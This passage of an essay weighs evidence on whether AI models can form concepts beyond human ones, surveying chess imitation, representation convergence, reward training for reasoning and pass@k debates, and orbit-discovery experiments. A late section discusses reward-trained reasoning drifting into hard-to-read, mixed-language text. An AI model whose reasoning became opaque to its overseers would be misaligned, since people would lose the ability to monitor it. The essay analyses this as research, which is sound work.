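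This refutes the claim that the training objective stops rewarding improvement at the human level, but it doesn't show that any model will get that far. Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much Yudkowsky had meant to prove. One defended him by saying that he was describing the direction training pushes models, and agreed that the best possible score is little guide to what a particular system can achieve. Another pointed out that a more intelligent person would also do better at the task of being human, yet most people don't become geniuses by practicing it. Yudkowsky himself did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers.

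Another reason for doubt is that training lowers the average error over all texts, so a model gains most by learning what helps often, such as grammar, common facts and ordinary reasoning. Learning to factor numbers would help on very few pages. Once a model has made the easier gains, difficult cases make up more of the remaining error, but so does randomness that no predictor could remove.

Even superhuman prediction might not require a new concept. Anyone can factor 8,633 by trying the primes in turn, and a model that did so very quickly would be using an existing concept. To factor much larger numbers with a fixed amount of computation per token, a model would need a shortcut that no mathematician has published. Scientific results are a better example for Yudkowsky's side, because predicting chemistry experiments better than any chemist might well require a better theory of chemistry.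 But a model might also do this by memorizing more papers than any chemist has read.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model could surpass the people it learned to imitate. They trained small transformers to predict game records one character at a time, using a dataset of about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning. They then rated each model on 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

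The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely answer. If the model gives a move probability $p$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays the move with a probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. If it predicts one move at 40% and two others at 30% each, then at a temperature of 0.1 it plays the first move about 90% of the time. The successful models ran at 0.001, where they almost always played the move they gave the highest probability.

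Always playing the most likely move is like letting the players vote. Suppose 11 players choose independently between two moves, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least six of them are right is

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11} \binom{11}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,11-j} \approx 0.75$$

The players' majority vote is right about 75% of the time, though none of them has learned anything. If each player were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 25% of the time. Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player but strengthens those that most players share.

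Weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different positions. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions.

Voting also requires varied players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves were less varied in common positions. Another possible explanation is that such a small model, playing without a view of the board, could not get much beyond 1500 whatever it learned from. Prediction alone can produce stronger play. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a later model, trained without rewards or search, that beat the model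 trained on players up to 1500 by 163 games to seven, with 30 draws. This is unsurprising because the older model had learned only from weak players.

The gain from voting requires no new concept. A thousand weak players could make the same improvement by voting on every move, and the test for the speed-only view allows people as many colleagues as they want. The model had to do more than count votes, because most positions after about the 15th move occur in only one game. It had to estimate what players would do in positions that nobody had reached, and its internal states reflected who was winning, but weak players also understand the concept of winning. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

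### From voting to combining knowledge

Abreu and colleagues distinguish voting from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of people and places, linked by facts such as who was born where. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs.

When the experts made independent mistakes, voting worked even if each was usually wrong. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the others gave many different wrong answers.

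Voting fails if most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers comment on the law more often than other people do, so the most common answer to a legal question may come from lawyers. In the experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, and the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

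A model can also combine what different experts know. If one expert knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town, a model that learned from both might be able to name the river in the composer's birthplace, though neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it scored above 60%, because some expert had known the answer to each half of the question.

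None of the three requires a new concept. Even combining knowledge produces only new facts about relations the writers already understood, such as "born in". Someone with a large library and enough time could work out the same facts. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources had. Skill discovery is what would count against the speed-only view.

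Their explanation of how models combine facts also suggests how prediction could produce new concepts. Training can favor a general rule for combining two facts if the rule is simpler than memorizing every answer. The same preference for simplicity could favor a concept that no writer had, if the writing contains evidence for it. For example, if thousands of bakers described their failed loaves online, a model might predict the descriptions better by recognizing dough that rose quickly and then stalled than by relying on the bakers' own explanations. Researchers could test whether models discover such concepts by training one only on texts written before a known discovery.

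### Whether networks converge on one representation

Another approach is to compare the representations inside trained networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and they gave three reasons to expect it:

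- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image network represented the pictures and a language model represented the captions. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbors in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text generally agreed more with the image networks. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbors matched. With the 1,024 pairs in the test, chance would give about a tenth of a match. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflected major differences or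 strong agreement obscured by noise.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that part of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated, because wider networks produce more accidental similarity and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the pairings between pictures and captions to measure the score that chance alone would produce. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart they were.

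In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubted that even the neighbors matched closely. A collection of 1,024 items may contain only a few cars, so a photograph of a car has the same neighbors in both networks. In a much larger collection, the image network might place the photograph nearest to a car seen from the same angle, while the language model places its caption nearest to one about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that both learned from text, or both from images, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The two kinds of network apparently share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions raised the score only up to a point, and recent language models that did better on reasoning tests did not continue the earlier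 rise in agreement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these reassessments, is somewhat more favorable to convergence. It linked all the items in each network by the shortest set of connections that joined them, then compared which pairs were linked. Agreement on these links remained after correcting for chance and generally rose with model capacity, so it was not limited to small neighborhoods. The agreement was much weaker when the distances also had to match. More capable networks therefore seem to agree increasingly on which things are related, but much less on how closely.

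These studies compare networks with one another, so even perfect convergence would not show that the shared concepts were human. If every strong network arrived at the same concept and no human had it, the speed-only view would be false. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build humanlike systems, so networks could converge on humanlike representations because of their designers' choices, even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

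### How models and people sort the same things

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) asked two models to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects and used them to place each object along 66 dimensions. People could interpret these dimensions, and the resulting map resembled patterns of human brain activity as well as a map made from human choices.

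The resemblance is incomplete. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a similar comparison that used a language model's representations to predict which object people would pick. The predictions were less accurate than roughly 68%, the maximum that the agreement between people would allow. People disagree about many of these choices, so a mismatch between a model and one person need not mean that the model's concepts are unlike human ones.

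Shani and colleagues took 1,049 items from classic psychological data, grouped them by their representations in more than 40 language models, and compared the groups with 34 human categories, such as furniture and birds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. They were much worse at capturing how typical each item was of its category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but the correlation between such ratings and the models' representations was below 0.2 for most models. The models' groups were also more compact than human categories, which Shani and colleagues interpret as a bias toward compression over richness of meaning.

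The typicality result is weaker evidence of alien concepts than it may seem. The test measured how close the representation of "robin" was to that of "bird", but a model could know that robins are typical birds without encoding typicality as closeness. More compact groups were also not associated with better performance on a standard test of knowledge, so the difference in compactness does not count against the speed-only view.

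Some differences between models and people come from what text leaves out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The models' ratings were close to people's on features such as emotion, but not on how things look and feel or how people use their bodies with them. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's, and the improvement was associated with GPT-4's additional training on images. In these cases, the models seem to lack part of a human concept rather than have a better one.

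Language can also make an image network more humanlike. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares networks with the same design and training pictures. Those trained to match a language model's representations agreed better with human similarity judgments than those trained to predict category labels. Text apparently contains much of the structure of human concepts that category labels leave out.

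Together, these comparisons support the first half of the ceiling argument, that models learn many human concepts from human text. They provide little evidence for the second half, that models learn nothing more. The studies mostly use everyday objects and common words, for which people's concepts already work well. And a test built from human categories can show that a model lacks or distorts a human concept, but it can't reveal additional concepts, because a model with every human concept and a hundred new ones could still get a perfect score.

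### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and that even the concepts they seem to share differ on close inspection. The new words they recommend would also help researchers avoid assuming that a machine's concepts are familiar. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment, but it might differ in systematic ways. The same caution applies to the 66 dimensions that Du and colleagues found, because people can easily recognize part of a pattern and overlook the rest.

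Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe anything new with existing words, at greater length. They consider this impractical, partly because people can combine short words, as in "houseboat", much more easily than long descriptions. This is a good argument for new words, but people can have a concept without having a word for it. English has no single word for the Dutch "gezelligheid", a kind of cozy sociability, but English speakers can recognize it once someone explains it.

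Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share people's concepts. They expect the gap to widen as machines become superhuman, because those machines will do things that people do not yet know how to do. But the chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained could do something that none of their teachers could, without needing any concept that the teachers lacked.

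Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary to show how such words might work. They trained only the list of numbers that represented each new word, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer, so that people could see what kinds of answers met it. Length and variety are existing concepts, and it is unclear whether the model's standard of quality contained anything new.

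## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: new ability or faster sampling

A base model learns only from text, but developers now also train language models by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number or code that has to pass tests. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was among the first large examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with a model that anyone could download, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A right answer earns the reward even if a person would not have reached it the same way, so this training could in principle take a language model beyond its human sources, as self-play did for AlphaZero. Researchers disagree about whether it does, or only makes the model faster at finding solutions it could already produce.

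### The training loop

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of responses, often eight or 16. Each contains some written reasoning and a final answer. The responses differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each response a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
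3. The program compares each reward with the group's average $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the others less likely.

If two responses out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, each right response gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

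The checker scores only the final answer, but training can still improve the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a quarter of the responses reason soundly and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the rest. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.375. Responses with sound reasoning earn 0.525 more than that on average, and those with flawed reasoning earn 0.175 less. But a flawed method that happens to give right answers also earns rewards.

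### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Some researchers expect this kind of learning to go far beyond human knowledge. Two of them are David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. They think models have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies.

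Silver and Sutton also think that rewards based on human opinion limit how good an AI can become. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the AI can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They therefore want rewards that measure consequences, such as the tensile strength of a new material or a student's exam results. An AI can also generate more experience to learn from as it improves. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

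Silver and Sutton think an AI must test its predictions against the world or become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An AI trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each set of ideas through such tests.

This is a good argument that imitation is not enough, but a weaker one that today's reward training will produce new concepts, because 100 million proofs could all use familiar ideas. The argument's main precedent is self-play in board games, where learning is easier. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a language model typically chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at every step. A language model starting from random text would almost never earn a reward, so developers have to start from a base model.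 *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this limits what the model can learn. Text very unlike the base model's usual output is usually nonsense and earns nothing, so training mostly reinforces what the base model already tended to write.

### Counting attempts

To test this, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

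$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers collect $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes at least one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average this over all the problems. With one attempt, the average measures how reliable a model is. With hundreds, it measures roughly what share of the problems the model can solve at all. A model can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average for one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the average for 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

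### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many models. They tested base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, against reward-trained versions of the same models on six sets of mathematical problems. They made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures, starting from models that already had some further training. The reward-trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but the models without reward training overtook them, usually after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

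Longer training widened the gap in one experiment, which used a 7-billion-weight model and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for factual questions, where the trained models' lead narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

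If reward training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, it makes the model faster without giving it new abilities. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, and one that solves it 60% of the time needs fewer than two. Anyone with a reliable checker could get the same result by running more copies of the base model. The speed-only view would then be right about what reward training adds, although the base model's rare solutions might contain ideas that no person has had.

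Yue and colleagues also compared six training methods on the same 821 problems. At 256 attempts, three of them ended level with the base model or slightly above it, so the results do not show that training always reduces what a model can solve. The test can also detect larger gains, since a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

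The comparison also becomes much less informative with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues note that even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Likewise, AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some small probability to every game the trained program later played, but that doesn't show that it could already play Go. A base model's success is good evidence of an existing ability if it takes a few hundred attempts, but not if it takes billions.

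### Right answers from bad reasoning

Wen and colleagues object that a model can reach a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They had another language model judge the reasoning in each response several times, and they checked some of its judgments by hand.

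The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its reward-trained version when only the final answer had to be right, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. But the two models differed little on two easier sets, which the base model could solve with correct reasoning within a few attempts, and not at all on Minerva.

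Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among problems that the base model rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six hard AIME problems, though these samples are small. Lucky guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. Wen and colleagues probably explain part of the base models' recovery in mathematics, but not all of it.

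### Problems the base model never solved

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, or about 460,000 responses, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it. ProRL, a 2025 project led by Mingjie Liu, trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of problems, and reported that the trained model could solve some problems the starting model could not.

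Four members of the ProRL team later helped to test that claim with far more attempts per question, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the test (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*). The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On one set of hard puzzles about coloring networks, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, yet both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, it still did better than its starting model at the largest number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared eight trained models with their starting models, and every one lost more questions than it gained. Long training therefore produced some new abilities, but only in a few areas, and it weakened the models elsewhere.

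Controlled tasks provide stronger evidence of new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles in an invented language based on the game *Manufactoria*. In the game, the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the colored tape they carry. A model with 4 billion weights failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

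Ordinary reward training could not start, because no response ever succeeded. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving each program partial credit for the share of tests it passed. After about 100 steps, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about another 450 steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. They call this jump grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period without any.

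The same recipe failed on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles. In a separate test, models that learned to write programs simulating bouncing balls could then combine skills they had practiced separately, solving 60 to 70% of some unseen combinations. But their success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly, and those problems are the most likely to need a new concept.

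### Building shortcuts from basic steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled everything a model trained on, so they could see exactly what it had learned. They invented a small language in which certain strings of letters shrink to a single letter, and trained the model from scratch on these basic steps. They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out solutions to the harder problems in basic steps.

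The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", the trained model could rewrite "bae" directly as "a". It reused many of these shortcuts in later problems. A model trained only to copy its own successful responses also copied any invalid steps they contained. Reward training suppressed such steps because they were more common in failed attempts.

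The researchers repeated the test with an existing language model of 4 billion weights, using the task of simplifying logical circuits. After training, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve by basic steps, given 16 attempts at each. Before training, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one simplification in seven of nine cases, although nobody had shown it that simplification and no training problem had required it.

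These shortcuts count as concepts because the model could reuse them and they shortened its solutions. They were not new to people, since any student of logic can derive them. The experiment therefore shows that reward training can form concepts the base model did not use, but not that it can form concepts people lack.

### What the base model has to supply

Differences in what the base model could do before training may explain several results that seem to conflict. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes whether the base model ever produces a complete solution from whether it can carry out each step. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training mainly makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but never puts them together, it may still learn nothing, because there is no success to reward. Qu observed such failures in small models, and training began to work after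 they were given a modest number of examples that combined the steps.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for algebra problems joined into chains. After a model had seen examples with two parts, reward training extended its ability to chains of three to five. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could solve each part alone. But once a model can combine some skills, it may reuse them widely. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. The models went on to solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not practiced.

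Reinforcement learning can produce a new ability by making existing steps more frequent. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, each of which the base model takes 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model takes all three about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately until the model takes it 90% of the time, the model takes all three in about 73% of attempts. People also make many discoveries by combining known steps, so a defender of the speed-only view can accept this example. Such a combination would challenge the view only if it produced a useful idea that no person had had.

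Earlier training also affects the outcome. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reward training applied directly to a partly trained base model raised its school mathematics scores with both one attempt and 32 attempts. When the model first learned to imitate worked solutions, reward training only made its existing answers more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised scores even at 256 attempts in three families of models. But the method relied on a teacher's guidance for the hardest problems, so the models may not have discovered the new reasoning themselves.

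### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used small models. Wen and colleagues explain that reward training is expensive, so most studies have used models with at most 32 billion weights. Several of the 2026 studies used 7 billion or fewer. The experiments also mostly test single answers, while frontier systems can search for information, run programs and respond to the results.

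*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools make a difference, using a 7-billion-weight model that could search a small collection of texts. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, reward training raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100, and the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. The paper concludes that reward training expands what such systems can do, but the evidence is weak because chance could easily produce a difference of five problems gained and one lost.

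Some evidence suggests that larger models benefit more from reward training. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-weight model more than 10,000 steps of reward training, and it did worse than a model of the same size trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on more text improved faster under reward training. It also found that reward training mainly raised success on the first attempt, while success over many attempts depended more on the scale of the earlier training. A frontier model starts with more skills to combine and already solves more problems often enough to learn from them.

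The small-model results are therefore good evidence that reward training can produce large gains without new abilities, but weak evidence that it added no new abilities to the systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Outside researchers can rarely check, because most frontier developers do not release their base models. DeepSeek did, and comparing thousands of attempts by its large base model with thousands by R1-Zero, the version that received only reward training, would provide better evidence than any of the small-model results.

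### Reasoning that is harder to read

Because the reward depends on the answer, a model's written reasoning does not have to stay readable. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones. There are early signs of a drift away from readable language. Wen and colleagues recount that DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read and that it mixed languages.

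DeepSeek dealt with this before the main reward training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the company heavily filtered more than 100,000 samples of reasoning, mostly R1-Zero's own, and trained the base model on them. Readable reasoning in a finished model may therefore be partly the developers' choice, so it is not good evidence that the model has only familiar concepts.

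Unreadable reasoning is also weak evidence that a model has new concepts. A solution that switches between languages may use only words people already understand. The merged steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues found would look mysterious to anyone who did not know the rules, but each can be broken down into basic steps. The model developed them because it had limited space, and people abbreviate for the same reason.

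Researchers could test whether a model's strange notes are just shorthand by rewriting them in plain language and letting the model continue from there. If it did equally well, the notes were probably shorthand. If every careful rewriting made it fail, the notes might contain an idea the rewriters missed, or the model might just work better with its own style of text.

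## Tests of whether models form new theories and methods

Reward training can give a language model shortcuts that its base model never used, but people already knew the shortcuts that researchers have examined closely. A more direct test for new concepts is to give a system data or an open question and see whether it produces a theory or method that nobody has shown it.

Several researchers have used planetary orbits for this, because the history of the human discovery is well known. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very well but applied to little else. Later in the century Isaac Newton derived the same ellipses from a force that acts between any two bodies:

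$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton could also use the concepts of force and mass to explain the tides and the fall of an apple.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also arrives at Newton's concepts. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote out each system's positions at regular intervals as a sequence. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position, using about 20 billion tokens of these sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen.

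To find out what the model had learned, the researchers tested how it generalized from a few examples. Any small set of examples fits many possible rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of those rules over others. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's law needs only a few measurements of force to fill in the rest. The researchers trained the model further on the forces at 1% of the points along orbits in our solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

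They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's. When they took five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample, so the examples were good enough to identify the law.

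The model may have had little need to learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of the simulation, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and Kepler's rules were enough to predict it. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the model could hardly have inferred the mass from the path. The researchers partly allowed for the problem with mass by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. Since the masses in a system stay the same, the model then only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression again produced a nonsensical formula.

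Models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello had a similar gap. They chose legal moves about 90% of the time or more. One of them had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, but when researchers trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong while the resulting board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

This limits Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Better prediction requires a better theory only if nothing simpler predicts as well, and a collection of narrower rules predicted these orbits just as well. The result may not carry over to large language models, whose training text covers tides, satellites and falling apples as well as orbits. A single theory that helps with all of these is more useful to such a model than to one trained only on elliptical orbits.

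*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the reason for the transformer's failure remained unclear, and looks for the inductive biases that would lead a transformer to learn Newtonian forces. One plausible factor is how many past positions the model receives as input. A model given hundreds of them can continue an ellipse without representing force. If it receives only the last two, it can infer the planet's approximate position and velocity, but must compute the acceleration to predict the next position.

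### Newton's law from a network built for physics

A neural network had already helped to recover Newton's law, from real observations, three years before the transformer failed to. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network calculated the acceleration $a_i$ of each body as

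$$a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the output of a small neural network that receives the relative position of bodies $i$ and $j$ and one adjustable number for each body, $m_i$ and $m_j$. Gradient descent adjusted both the network's weights and these numbers until the calculated accelerations matched the observed ones.

Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of what the small network computed. The search weighed each formula's accuracy against its length, and the best formula was Newton's. Their new estimates of the masses using this formula were nearly perfect. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

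The network had to learn the masses, the constant and how the force depends on distance. But Lemos and colleagues had built in the idea that bodies have masses and exert forces on one another. They calculated each body's acceleration by dividing the force on it by its mass $m_i$, which is Newton's second law. They also set $f_{ji} = -f_{ij}$, which is the third law, that two bodies pull on each other equally hard in opposite directions. They used only relative positions and rotated the data at random during training, so that the law would be the same in every place and direction. The search also favored short formulas.

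"Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning" argues that nobody can discover a theory without making some assumptions, and that Newton also built on other people's work. But Newton's achievement included the second and third laws of motion, and in this study people supplied both. The machine then found the correct formula for gravity within that human framework. Someone who thinks AI will surpass humans only through speed and compute would expect this kind of success. Running symbolic regression directly on the raw data would have taken far longer.

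*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports that a network trained on gravitational data came to describe the system by combinations of two quantities, the distance between the bodies and how fast it changes. These are existing concepts, but the network was not programmed to use them. Its design still assumed that a few hidden quantities, changing smoothly according to a rule, could describe the system. This is a small piece of evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a network with little guidance arrived at quantities that physicists also use.

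### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of the same experiment. According to the news report *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider success a sign of artificial general intelligence. He has also asked whether a program that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go.

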